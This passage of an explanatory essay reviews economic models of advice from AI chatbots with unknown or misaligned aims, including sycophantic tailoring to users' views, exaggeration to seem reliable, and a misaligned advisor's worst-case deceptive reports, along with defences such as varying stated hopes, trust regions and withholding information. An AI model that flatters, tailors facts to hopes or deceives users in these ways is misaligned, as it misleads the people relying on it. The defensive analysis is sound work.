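With these weights, the model should report 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. Because both figures are very high, training rewards the model little for telling the two patients apart. With equal weights, it should report 10% and 50%, so training rewards the distinction more. The effect can reverse at very low probabilities, where heavy weights make small differences more important, so equal weights are not always better.

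An advisor that estimates the probability first and then applies a threshold can also serve people with different priorities. It could use the same 10% estimate to send a patient with a 5% threshold to the doctor and tell one with a 30% threshold to stay at home. If training built in one set of priorities, the developer would have to undo their effect for every patient who didn't share them, and could not recover distinctions the model had never learned.

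Autor and colleagues tested image classifiers, which produce a probability that a developer can adjust. A chatbot usually gives its recommendation directly, so the developer would have to separate the risk estimate from the recommendation. The developer could, for instance, have the model estimate the risk before it sees the user's payoffs, since payoffs in the prompt shifted the small models' estimates.

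## Using advice when the objective stays unknown: three proposals

A provider can publish its chatbot's threshold or ask users about their error costs, but this helps only if users can trust it to do so honestly. Users who can't trust it can still ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, limit how far any answer changes their mind, or limit what they tell the advisor. Economists have recently modelled all three options.

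### Why tailored advice is hard to learn from

An observer can infer an advisor's threshold or bias from a series of recommendations only if the advisor treats everyone alike, but chatbots often adapt to the person asking. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user mentions strong scientific backing, and the chatbot calls the evidence "quite encouraging". The other suggests fasting is mostly a fad, and the chatbot says the case for it "so far looks weak".

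Neither user could discover this from their own conversation. A longer record would not help much, because it would reflect the user's views more than the advisor's. He and colleagues found that people expect a chatbot to gamble somewhat as they would themselves. An advisor that adapts to each user will keep seeming to confirm this mistaken assumption, so users will conclude that it shares their own attitude to risk.

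The usual explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate a model's answers. Cheng and Reshidi show that it can also result from how users check answers. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as on the topics it advertises. A reliable advisor has strong evidence, so its estimates move further from what the user already believed. A less reliable advisor can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating.

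Suppose the advertised chatbot's evidence justifies moving 90% of the way from the user's belief to what the evidence indicates, but only 60% of the way on the user's topic. If nobody checks its answers, the chatbot does best to overstate the gap between the user's belief and its own estimate by 22%. If users check every answer, the best exaggeration falls to 4%. But if they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the chatbot does best to move some answers closer to what the user already believes. Users who check only the advice that surprises them may therefore encourage flattery. The model assumes that users know the company's policy for reporting answers. Real users don't, but companies could still learn from experience which answers go unchecked.

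### Changing stated preferences and beliefs

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, study an AI that knows more than the user about a politically relevant fact. Its objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it tilts its messages towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less than they would from an honest advisor because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs.

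In Conlon and Schwardmann's more optimistic model, the size of a slant does not affect how far apart users' choices end up, as long as users expect the slant. Which model is more accurate depends on how strongly an AI's answers respond to the facts. Testers usually can't measure this directly, because they can't change the facts and may not know them. Egorov and Sonin show that testers can infer it by varying the user's stated preference and stated belief independently.

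A weighted average, much simpler than their model, illustrates the idea. Suppose a user asks how many jobs in every 1,000 a higher minimum wage would cost. The AI's honest estimate is 20. The user expects 10 and, as a supporter of the policy, hopes for 0. The AI's answer is

answer = R × estimate + A × hoped-for figure + B × expected figure,

where R is 0.5, A is 0.3 and B is 0.2. It therefore answers 12, and a tester sees only that number. In a new conversation, the tester raises the hoped-for figure from 0 to 10 and leaves everything else unchanged. The answer rises by 3, so A is 0.3. In another, the tester restores the original hope but raises the expected figure from 10 to 20. The answer rises by 2, so B is 0.2. If the three weights add up to 1, R must be 0.5. The honest estimate behind the first answer was therefore (12 − 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = 20.

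Testers should vary the user's stated beliefs and hopes separately. An honest advisor might give some weight to a stated belief, since the user may have read something relevant, but a hope is no evidence of how many jobs the policy would eliminate. *AI Pandering* (2026) audits ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with different political personas. Comparing personas can reveal tailoring, but because a persona normally combines what someone wants with what they believe, the comparison can't easily distinguish flattery from respect for what the user might know.

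Answers also vary from one conversation to the next, as repeated shopping questions showed, and a low R magnifies this variation when the user tries to recover the AI's estimate. If the AI's answers typically vary by 5 jobs, a user who divides by an R of 0.5 doubles that error to 10, even if they know the tilt exactly. Because answers vary, a tester would also need about 44 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-job change caused by the user's hopes. An auditor could easily collect that many, but an ordinary user with two or three new conversations could detect only tailoring as blatant as in the fasting example.

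The calculation assumes that the weights add up to 1, so any part of the answer that does not come from the user must come from the facts. An advisor that told everyone "20" regardless of the evidence would respond to neither hopes nor beliefs, and the tester would conclude that R was 1 even though the advice contained no information. Likewise, a chatbot that sends everyone to the doctor, or promotes the same sponsor to everyone, would pass the test. The AI in Egorov and Sonin's model has only two goals, accuracy and pleasing the user, so their method is suited to detecting flattery but not a commission or a fixed excess of caution.

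Their model also predicts that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. The distortion from flattery matters most when a user's preferences and beliefs diverge, as with someone who wants a policy to work but doubts that it will. A user who already believes what they would like to believe is at less risk, presumably because the AI has less to gain by changing that belief.

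An AI's advice may change with the user's stated views for reasons other than trying to please the user. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied why AI models told left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party. According to Stanford's FSI research institute, they attribute this largely to the information the models could access. Hall writes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organizations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites remain open, and that models treat the campaigns' claims as neutral data.

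### When advice should depend on the user

Unlike an estimate of the facts, a recommendation should depend on what the user wants. In Huang and Ouyang's *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, an AI without any conflict of interest has to guess which of two kinds of investor it is advising. It knows the ideal portfolio for each kind and recommends an average of the two, weighted by q, its estimate of the probability that the investor is the bolder kind. The investor has a separate estimate, p, and corrects the recommendation for the difference between p and q.

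Suppose the investor expects the ideal share of stocks to be 80% for a bold investor and 20% for a cautious one, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The investor is 80% sure of being bold, but the AI puts the probability at 50%. The investor expects the AI to recommend 50% in stocks, but it recommends 55%. The extra 5 points could mean that the ideal share is higher than expected for both types. The investor's best response is to raise both figures by 5 points and weight them using their own 80% probability of being bold, which gives 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 25 = 73%. An investor who assumed that the AI had understood them would have put 55% in stocks.

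The correction is imperfect because a single number combines two unknown ones. Huang and Ouyang's formula for the resulting loss is

(p − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

In the example this is 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points, compared with 8 points without advice. The investor also loses something from being unsure which kind they are, whatever the AI recommends.

By this formula, the investor loses 0.04 with an AI that is certain the investor is bold and 0.077 with one that puts the probability at 60%, although both AIs are 20 points from the investor's own estimate. The loss is smaller with the certain AI because it describes one ideal portfolio exactly, while the other describes a blend of two. A better memory can also do harm if the AI and the investor start from different estimates. If a conversation raises the investor's estimate from 50% to 80%, an AI that started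 at 70% would end at 90% if it took in everything, but would match the investor at 80% if it took in only two-fifths of what it heard.

Huang and Ouyang simulated these conversations with GPT-5 as both advisor and investor, using 500 profiles from a US household survey. The simulated investor's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 85.4% during the questions and answers, and to 87.0% after the recommendation. Most of the benefit came from working out what the investor wanted. No human investors took part, so real people might gain less from the questions or correct the advice less well.

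The model's most doubtful assumption is that the investor knows what the AI has guessed about them. Users could ask the chatbot what it has assumed, but chatbots can describe their own error costs poorly and may do no better here. It is safer to ask for two recommendations, one for a bold investor and one for a cautious investor. Anyone can make this request, and in the model it reveals both ideal portfolios and removes the need for a correction.

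### Limiting how far advice can change a decision

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, make no assumption about the pattern of an advisor's errors. With a known probability, the advisor honestly reports how likely it thinks something is. Otherwise it may say anything, and the user chooses the rule for using the advice that works best against the worst it could say. The worst case represents the user's inability to rule anything out, and Dworczak and Smolin do not claim that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from the user's, would be actively hostile.

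They prove that the best rule is to accept reported probabilities within a certain range, which they call the trust region, and to replace more extreme ones with a value at its edge. In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to order more tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and a needless test is as bad as a missed illness. The AI's honest estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. The doctor also has independent evidence from talking to the patient.

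Suppose the AI is honest with a probability of 75%, and the doctor treats every report below some limit L as L, and every report above 1 − L as 1 − L. A dishonest AI then does most harm by reporting less than L when its true estimate is above 50%, and more than 1 − L when its true estimate is below 50%. Reports below L therefore come from honest AIs in 0.75 × L of all cases, with an average true probability of L/2. They come from dishonest AIs in 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of all cases, with an average true probability of 0.75. Treating these reports as L is correct if L is also the average true probability behind them:

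(0.75 × L × L/2 + 0.125 × 0.75) / (0.75 × L + 0.125) = L.

This simplifies to 3L² + L − 0.75 = 0, so L is about 0.36. The doctor should accept reports between 36% and 64%, treating lower ones as 36% and higher ones as 64%. The doctor can safely accept moderate reports because a dishonest AI can do more harm with an extreme one. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other probabilities of honesty.

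| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports the doctor accepts as stated |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If there is a 50% chance that the AI is dishonest, a dishonest AI can make its reports uninformative by always reporting the opposite of what an honest one would. A report of 20% would then be equally likely to mean 20% or 80%. These average to 50%, which was already the doctor's estimate.

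The rule stops the AI from determining the doctor's decision alone. Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30%. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined probability is 89%, and the doctor should order the test. If the rule reduces the report to 64%, the combined probability is 43%, and the doctor should not. When a missed illness is worse than a needless test, the range shifts upwards, so the doctor accepts stronger warnings but discounts reassurance more.

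A patient at home often has only two options and no evidence beyond what they have told the chatbot. The rule then tells them either to follow the advice completely or to ignore it. In the cough example, users who rate the harm of a needless visit as 3 and that of a missed illness as 7 would stay at home without advice. Honest probabilities would reduce the total harm among 100 such people by 30, while the worst possible advice would increase it by 243. They should therefore follow the chatbot only if the probability that it is honest is above 243/(243 + 30), or 89%.

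Advice can be useful with less trust when there are many possible answers, because it is then harder for a dishonest advisor to cancel out an honest one. Suppose there are ten equally likely diagnoses, and an AI that knows the right one is honest only 20% of the time. Even if it lies the rest of the time, the diagnosis it names is right 20% of the time, twice as often as a random guess. With N equally likely diagnoses, such an AI can be useful whenever its probability of honesty is above 1/N.

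The rule depends heavily on the probability that the AI is honest, which nobody knows for a particular chatbot. The doctor also has to know how widely the AI's honest estimates are spread. A hospital could estimate that spread from past cases, but honesty would be harder to estimate because an AI that had behaved well so far might behave differently later. Ordinary users could apply the idea only roughly, by refusing to let one extreme answer settle an important decision without support from another source. They would lose some good advice but limit the damage from a single bad answer.

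### Limiting what the advisor knows

Another way to restrict an untrustworthy advisor is to give it less information. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask which patient attributes a hospital should reveal to an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned. The hospital knows from past data what share of patients need a treatment, but not how an additional attribute, such as diet, relates to that need, so it asks the AI. It rejects any answer that contradicts the known share. Otherwise, it treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. Each correct treatment scores 1, each needless treatment scores −1, and each untreated patient scores 0.

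Suppose 40 of 100 patients need treatment, and an attribute divides the 100 into groups of 40 and 60. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats that group and gains 40. A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Because this matches the known total of 40, the hospital would treat all 60 patients in the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and lose 60.

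A rarer attribute limits the damage. If fewer than 20 patients have it, the other group has more than 80, and the AI can't persuade the hospital to treat that group because it would have to claim that more than 40 of them need treatment, which the hospital knows is false.

| Patients the attribute identifies | Best result with an aligned AI | Worst result with a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
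| Just under 20 | almost +20 | almost −20 |
| 40 | +40 | −60 |

A hospital that weights the two results by the probability of each kind of AI should reveal the common attribute if the probability that the AI is aligned is above two-thirds. If that probability is between one-half and two-thirds, the hospital should reveal only the rarer attribute. If it is below one-half, the hospital should reveal neither.

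When less than a third of patients need treatment, a hospital that cares only about the average result should reveal everything or nothing rather than choose the middle option, because each additional patient the AI can identify adds as much to the best result as to the worst. A limited attribute is still useful to a hospital that caps harm. If 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept needless treatment for at most 10%, it should reveal attributes that single out no more than 10% of patients.

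Fudenberg and Liang find a better compromise if the hospital can also limit how informative an attribute might be. For intermediate levels of trust, the hospital should choose attributes that can prove that a patient needs treatment but can never prove that a patient doesn't. Any group the AI selects will then include some people who need treatment, which reduces the harm a misaligned AI can do. When 30% of patients need treatment, consulting the AI becomes worthwhile once the probability of alignment passes 29%, instead of 50%.

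These results rely on the hospital being able to find an attribute that divides patients in any proportion it wants, and on its data being accurate enough to expose a false total. An individual has no such data, but can still decide what to tell a chatbot. Withholding information about wealth might help with a sponsored travel assistant, since the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed rich. Withholding medical facts can do harm, since ChatGPT Health exaggerated minor complaints far more often when it had no test results or other findings. On a factual question, users could give the facts and leave out what they hope to hear, which has no downside if the advisor is honest. The chatbot may still infer their hopes from the wording of the question or from past conversations.

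### What each method requires

| Method | What someone has to know | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing stated hopes and beliefs | That the facts are the same in each version, and how much answers vary | An auditor; a user only for blatant tailoring |
| Correcting for the AI's guess about the user | What the AI has assumed | A user, by asking for advice for each kind of person |
| Accepting only moderate reports | The probability of honesty and the spread of honest estimates | A hospital with good records; a user only as a rough rule |
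| Restricting information | How many people in each group need help | A hospital or auditor; a user only by choosing what to mention |

An auditor can also protect people who would never run such tests themselves. But if a provider changes its model often, the auditor has to repeat the tests, because a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. The methods partly complement each other. Changing the hopes a user states would expose a flatterer, which a trust region does not distinguish from a saboteur. That test would miss a fixed bias, but a trust region limits the harm from it.

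### When the advisor is merely cautious

Preparing for the worst can mean ignoring useful advice when the real problem is milder. Suppose a user with the cough counts a missed illness as 19 times as bad as a needless visit, so their threshold is 5%. The average risk among the 100 people is 8.7%, so without advice they should all go to the doctor. Honest probabilities would let the 70 people with a 1% risk stay at home. Counting each needless visit as 1 unit of harm, this would reduce total harm by 56 units, while the worst possible advice would increase it by 130. Under Dworczak and Smolin's rule, these people should therefore ignore the chatbot unless the probability that it is honest is above 70%.

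Now suppose the chatbot has a 60% chance of being honest, and otherwise tells everyone that their risk is 60%. Only the honest version reports a risk of 1%, so anyone who hears that figure can safely stay at home. On average, 42 of the 100 people would hear it. The worst-case rule would send all 42 to the doctor, because it allows for a chatbot that reassures seriously ill people, which the alarmist version never does.

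Withholding information can waste good advice in the same way. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, an AI whose only misalignment was a strong aversion to missing patients who needed treatment would identify the same 40 patients as an aligned AI. It could not add more, because the hospital knows the total. A hospital that thought the AI was probably not fully aligned would reveal nothing and treat nobody, forgoing the gain of 40 that this cautious AI would have provided. Fudenberg and Liang leave this kind of partial alignment to future work.

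To use these milder rules safely, a user needs evidence that the advisor errs only towards caution. The triage test of ChatGPT Health showed that experience with minor complaints cannot provide this evidence.
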